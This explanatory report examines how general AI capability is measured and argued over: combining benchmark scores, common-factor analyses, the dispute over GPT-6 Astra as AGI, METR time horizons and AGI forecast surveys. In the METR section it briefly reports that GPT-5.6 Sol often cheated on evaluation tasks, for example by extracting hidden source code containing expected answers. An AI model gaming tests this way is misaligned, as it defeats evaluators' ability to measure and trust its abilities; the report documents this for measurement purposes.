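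Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces the zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth would have given about 39%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of rules for combining scores, from the ordinary average to one stricter than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. In support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

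Even an ordinary average assumes that points have the same value everywhere. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The last few points may be much harder to earn than the first few.

### How much should a physical ability count?

If we added a physical ability to GPT-5's scores, gave it a score of zero and weighted all eleven abilities equally, the average would fall from 57% to about 52%. If the physical ability had half the total weight, the average would be 28.5%.

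Giving physical work one eleventh of the total makes it count as much as auditory processing, while giving it half makes it count as much as all the mental abilities combined. We could also base the weight on the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate that physical activities take up about 35% of American working hours, which would give GPT-5 a score of 37%. That weight suits someone studying the effects of AI on jobs, but it would change with the economy.

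The zero is also an assumption, since Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test physical skills. A language model without a robot can't demonstrate manual skill, but it might earn some points if the physical ability included controlling equipment.

### Do AI benchmark scores share a common factor?

A single measure would be easier to defend if one underlying ability explained performance on many tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that general intelligence, or *g*, was the cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

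Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and doctoral-level science. One weighted sum captured 90% of the variation.

Some of that agreement comes from general progress, since newer AI models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. That is still a strong common factor, although 19 models is a small sample.

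Larger studies have also found that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor accounted for about 66%. Ilić and Gignac described what the tests measured as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve new kinds of problems.

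However, some studies find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which skill at predicting text was a separate factor from reasoning. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, that analysis also found a third factor, comprehension. The blog attributes such conflicts between studies partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability, and adds that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

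Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialize. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. In a separate analysis that added models one at a time in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

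Krakauer's other evidence of specialization is that most correlations between benchmarks became negative after the common factor was removed, with an average of −0.24. Much of this is probably a mathematical effect of removing the factor. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 even without real trade-offs between abilities. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, because scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science still rose and fell together.

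### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index now uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks, so it can compare models with no benchmarks in common.

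The scale also predicts results that weren't used to build it. Another research group had estimated models' time horizons, which measure how long people need for tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that one number can be useful, although scores on the scale and time horizons both rise over time.

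Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number describes a model, though they don't believe it does so fully. The errors in their predictions show that models specialize to some extent. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern. The main component captured about half of the variation in a broad set of benchmarks. A much weaker second component favoured models good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized this profile as Claude's.

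### Why correlated scores don't prove general competence

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the main component. Models may have a single deep ability that makes them better at everything as it improves. Or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

If there is a deep ability, a model with high scores should also do well on a task that nobody has tested or trained for. If developers have instead paid separately for each improvement, those scores are little evidence of how it will do. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for separate abilities,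 but it isn't conclusive, because specialized training could still improve performance on other tasks.

A fair test would use an unusual benchmark that developers hadn't trained for and check whether models' scores on it followed the main component. Outsiders would struggle to design such a benchmark because they don't know what was in the training data.

Existing benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so even dissimilar benchmarks largely agree. But a model can take most of these tests entirely on a computer, so the results can't show whether the same factor extends to manual skill.

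The limited evidence on physical tasks is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's success at handling objects suggests that some general ability carries over, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on written questions about materials science disappeared when it had to operate a microscope.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove competence, because correlation measures how scores vary together, not how high they are. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a written plumbing exam, and then mend 1%, 2% and 3% of leaking pipes. The correlation between exam and repair scores is exactly 1, so we could use the exam scores to identify the best plumber, but we couldn't tell from them that all three models are terrible at repairs.

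### Weighting abilities by how central they are

Reynolds proposes giving more weight to abilities that others depend on. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but a system that can't store new memories can't build on experience. With equal weights, the two weaknesses count as equally serious.

Reynolds would base 60% to 90% of the weighting on how strongly each ability is related to *g* in people, and the rest on a judgement about which abilities make others possible. An illustrative set of weights gives:

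- 14% to reasoning
- 13% each to general knowledge and mathematics
- 12% each to reading and writing, and to working memory
- 8% each to visual and auditory processing
- 7% each to long-term memory storage and retrieval
- 6% to speed

With these illustrative weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. The argument for the weights was that equal weighting is too lenient towards a system with no memory storage, yet they make storage count for less than the original 10%. If storage had 30% of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

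The difficulty may come from using human data. Almost everyone can store new memories, so tests on people provide little evidence about what happens to a mind that can't. An ability's relation to *g* also shows only that it varies with other abilities, not that they depend on it. Reynolds acknowledges this and would revise the weights after experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

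Until then, Reynolds recommends publishing both the equally weighted score and the revised one. A difference of more than 10 points would signal that the system is uneven. A small difference doesn't show that a system is balanced, since GPT-5's is only about 7 points even though its scores on individual abilities range from 0 to 10.

### The case for reporting a profile

Many of these problems become less serious if researchers report a score for each ability, as Burnell and colleagues propose in their framework for Google DeepMind. A laboratory that wants an AI to run experiments overnight can check its scores for memory and equipment control, while a translation agency can ignore both. Fourati also accepts that no single number, including the one Fourati prefers, can fully describe general intelligence.

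A profile can also leave an untested ability blank. An average must either omit that ability, which makes the system look more complete than it is, or count it as zero, which treats a lack of evidence as failure. For GPT-5, leaving manual skill blank would be more accurate than either.

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights matter when each system is better at something, for example, when one is better at mathematics and the other at remembering instructions.

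Each score in a profile still combines several abilities. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing consists of full marks for recognizing speech, two points out of three for the quality of its voice, and no points for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. The model would suit a company that wants to transcribe meetings, but not a music teacher.

A profile also needs a standard for where AGI begins, but that standard can be a minimum for each ability instead of for the total. Burnell and colleagues come close to this by requiring a system to keep up with people in every faculty. Anyone who thinks AGI should be able to run a laboratory or a power station could add equipment control with its own minimum, without deciding how much it should count relative to mathematics.

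## Why did tests disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In an interview, Brockman said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Huang had already told a podcast in March that he thought AGI had been achieved, so Astra can't have been his original reason for thinking so. Huang's September post also mentioned the Nvidia computers used to train Astra, and Nvidia profits when companies believe that more computing power produces more intelligence.

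The AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement of AGI. He replied that the term no longer affected the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress at 80%.

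People can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, just as biologists know a great deal about viruses but still disagree about whether they are alive. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a real arrival would end the debate.

The scores below are for the September model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also came out after the dispute began.

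### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series that François Chollet began. It puts an agent into simple two-dimensional games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols, without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out both, and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take, so an agent that solves a game only after many wasted moves earns less credit.

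Earlier models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can continue without losing its earlier work.

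Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored almost perfectly with the adapter, even at the lowest setting, but its score with the standard harness depended heavily on the setting. This suggests that Astra could understand the games, and that it lost most of its points because it couldn't keep track of what it had already worked out.

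OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to make sense of the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

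The adapter preserves the model's own work but provides no instructions for winning, so Astra still had to solve the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the contrast. For customers who will use Astra with these features on, 99.9% is the more relevant score. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, which Astra couldn't do reliably.

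A near-perfect score may not be unique to Astra either. Strands Agents, a harness developer, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software and 30.16% without it. Strands Agents was testing its own product, but if the result is right, anyone who treats 99.9% as proof of AGI should consider Opus 5 AGI too.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the benchmark's games test only a small part of that. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

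### Which people did Astra beat?

ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person would. But at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for puzzle skill. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed that level, so Astra was compared only with people who succeeded.

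ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because a game can be solvable without every player solving it efficiently. Astra's score of 62.7% looks well below human level when compared with the first figure, but better than an average person's when compared with the second. The second comparison is only rough, since OpenAI appears to have based its estimate on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set.

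We can't tell from either comparison how Astra would do against experts. Two people could look at the same game records and disagree about whether Astra is AGI if one defines AGI by the performance of ordinary adults and the other by that of top professionals.

### From mathematics to office work

Astra's other results were just as uneven. These come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, which compares it with several rivals:

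| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra | Best result from another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
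| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

These percentages aren't on the same scale. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so 72.6% doesn't mean that Astra completed nearly three quarters of the tasks. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, but it is less than half of the available credit and doesn't measure the share of office work Astra can do.

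吴 thinks the pattern shows that Astra does best on tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, and still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. Five scores can't establish that, since the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, but the explanation fits other evidence about messy work.

Combining the results doesn't settle the question, because the overall score depends on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, although Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering. Even if Astra crossed a line that no earlier model had, neither index shows a large jump.

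OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and OpenAI has a benchmark, GDPval, that tests models on professional tasks from many occupations. But OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. A good score would have been more relevant to the Charter's definition than a score on puzzle games, though it wouldn't have proved that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

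### Questions a model may have seen

A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the questions or answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Scores can change a lot when the test is new, as OpenAI's cybersecurity results show. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were old enough that it might have read about them.

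OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. But Astra still outscored the older model, which is good evidence that it had really improved. Its perfect score was much weaker evidence of how it would do against a flaw that nobody had written about.

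Keeping questions private reduces the risk. ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games, so Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is less open to this objection than a score on a public test.

### How long a task can Astra complete?

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail after working on it all day.

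METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it finds the horizon:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It can use the same curve to find the 80% horizon.

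Huxiu gives Astra about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. These are press figures, and it describes them as how long Astra can work independently, which is a common misreading of METR's measure. If they are horizons of METR's kind, the curve through both points is roughly:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ 12)^0.6)

Here *t* is the length of the task in hours. The formula gives 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 70 minutes. Extending it to stricter standards gives about 18 minutes at 90% and 5 minutes at 95%, but these two figures are only illustrative because METR doesn't think its tasks can measure very high reliability accurately. Depending on how much reliability people require, they can say that Astra does a day and a half of work or that it can't be trusted with an hour's work.

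The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can check the result automatically may accept a 50% success rate, because a failed attempt does little harm and the agent can try again. Someone who lets an agent run a chemical reactor needs a success rate far above 80%.

The average also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, trying again will give the same result.

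Horizons become less certain as models improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and 12 hours is close to that limit. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, shows another difficulty. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates:

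| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Even with the usual rule, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. So we can't conclude from Astra's 12 hours that it was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

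Equal multiples of time aren't always equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both of Astra's reported figures are longer than 30 minutes, so the tenfold gap between them probably reflects a real difference in difficulty.

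### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

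In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but a computer can't easily mark a choice of research question.

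Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Estimates from real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

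Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours is about 23 times the 70 minutes Huxiu reports for Astra, while 70 minutes is only about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even a sixfold gap could change someone's mind about whether a system can do a job.

Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the first four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so this isn't evidence about Astra. Paying a bill or doing any of the other separate steps isn't hard for a modern model, but the AI also had to notice which steps mattered and when to say no, which clean tasks don't test.

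### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over many decades. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the best-known tests, the original, conversational Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

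The published results for Astra cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all of which take place on a computer. The society's list of tests also includes the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot attends university as a student, and it cites research on robots and driverless cars. OpenAI's launch results include no comparable tests and don't show Astra operating physical equipment.

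The robot tests matter only if the definition of AGI includes physical work as well as cognitive tasks. Under that definition, the September evidence left out a large part of what Astra would have to do.

The comparison also raises the question of which system the claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's AI can do, but only part of it is evidence about Astra. OpenAI could arguably count both models towards its own definition, because the Charter uses the plural "systems", but Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra.

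### The Marcus–Brundage test

When Huang said AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, responded with a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. It has ten very different tasks, and success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The AI must:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
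- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
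- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The test is unusually clear about how many tasks a system can fail. A system that can't write the prizewinning book or screenplay or make the discovery can score at most seven, so passing requires at least one achievement that very few people ever manage. The test is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI in that respect, but easier in that all the tasks except some kinds of scientific discovery can be done entirely at a computer.

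Astra's results are directly relevant to a few of the tasks. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it can learn new games, though simple ones, and its work on Navier–Stokes is evidence that it can formalize a proof. Benchmarks can't measure whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, so part of the verdict would still depend on the judges.

### The case that AGI already existed

Some researchers think AGI existed years before the September argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. A system that masters language can then attempt an open-ended range of other tasks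 and use other programs where it is weak.

Language doesn't play this role in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models, unlike people, have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities.

The argument is persuasive if "general" only describes breadth. By that standard Astra is AGI, but so were much weaker models, and Astra's launch didn't begin a new era. The argument doesn't show that Astra matches people at most of what they do, which many other definitions require.

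Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is a strange reason not to call it AGI, since AGI is supposed to match people, and most people would struggle to match Goertzel. His objection that Astra lacks a creative spark is more serious, but none of the benchmarks in the September dispute measured creativity directly.

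## How much does the definition change the forecast?

Published forecasts for AGI and similar milestones run from 2027 to 2116. Part of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events. Most report a median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened.

### A model car and three other tests

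One well-known forecast comes from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join. About 1,900 people have answered it, and in early December 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030.

The resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling the question, also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. One system has to do all of the following, each of which at least some people can do:

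- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when it has suitable actuators and instructions that a person could read
- average at least 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject
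- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the car's parts as it works. This rules out a bundle of specialized programs. OpenAI's Charter might allow such a bundle, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

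The question resolves as soon as a system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers credibly state that it has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark that AGI is here doesn't qualify, because he didn't claim that GPT-6 Astra had these abilities.

Engineers can supply the robot arms, so the system needs manual skill but not its own body. Assembling the car is probably the hardest of the four tests for current systems, because robots often fail at unfamiliar tasks. But one successful assembly is enough, so an unreliable robot could pass after many failed attempts. The criteria also don't limit the system's cost or how long it can take to build the car.

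### The weakly general question

Anthony (2020) set an easier test in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also on Metaculus. The Decoder describes its tasks as things a typical college graduate can easily do. They include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and without special training, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Again, one system must do everything and be able to explain itself, but it doesn't have to assemble anything.

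In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, a gap of about three years and two months. Robotics may account for only part of this gap, because the general question also replaces school mathematics and a video game with expert-level exams and programming problems, which could affect the date too.

The general question also leaves out some of the weakly general question's conditions, so a system could build the car and pass the exams without ever having played Montezuma's Revenge. The weakly general question might also stay open for a mundane reason, such as nobody arranging the right demonstration. The gap between the two forecasts would then understate the difference in difficulty.

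Forecasts for both questions have also changed while the criteria stayed the same. In October 2025, the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, about five years and eight months apart. The gap then shrank by about two and a half years. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but we can't conclude that from the dates alone.

The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved quickly in both directions. In June 2026, Metaculus put it at 23 June 2028, almost ten months later than the figure from the second half of the year. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier, but that month passed with the question still open.

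Forecasters on Manifold use the same criteria as the general question on Metaculus, yet their forecast is 2036. Some of the difference may arise because Manifold reports an expected value, which is an average. If someone thinks 2028, 2030 and 2050 are equally likely, their median is 2030 but their average is 2036, because the one late date raises the average.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The October 2023 survey is out of date as a forecast, but it is still the most striking evidence of how much wording matters.

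Some respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines working without help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

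| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

In all three surveys, the two dates are more than sixty years apart. The answers look inconsistent because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task in a roofer's job better and more cheaply than the roofer, they can presumably do the job, so we would expect the dates to be close together.

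Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupation group's forecast was 69 years later than the task group's, but they describe some differences between the questions. Before the occupation group gave a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them focus on the hardest cases. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the occupation group would have had to expect a lot of disruption for this to explain the whole gap. Some respondents may also think that a job involves more than its individual tasks.

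Physical work is a poor explanation for the difference between the forecasts, because both definitions include it. The researchers also weren't especially pessimistic about robots. They gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

The later date also does not include time for businesses to adopt the machines, since the occupation question told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Adoption time therefore does not explain the gap, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

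Even the format of the question changed the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a given probability, such as 50%, while the other half gave the probability they saw by a given year. For the question about every task, the first group reached a 50% chance in 17 years, or 2040, and the second in 34 years, or 2057.

The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

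### A panel that left out physical work

A more recent survey avoids physical work altogether. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports what a panel of AI experts and other forecasters said in April and May. Its definition of AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
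- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, not when it would actually exist. They first gave the probability that this agreement would happen before 2100, then the year they expected it, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

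People who quote 2050 without the condition make AGI sound closer than the experts did. If we multiply the conditional chances by 80%, the overall chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two separate questions doesn't necessarily give the median overall chance.

Experts could also take time to agree that AGI exists after it has been built. Four scholars in San Diego already think it exists and many of their colleagues disagree, so a large panel might take years to reach a majority even if the AI stopped improving. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post adds to the uncertainty by describing AGI as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

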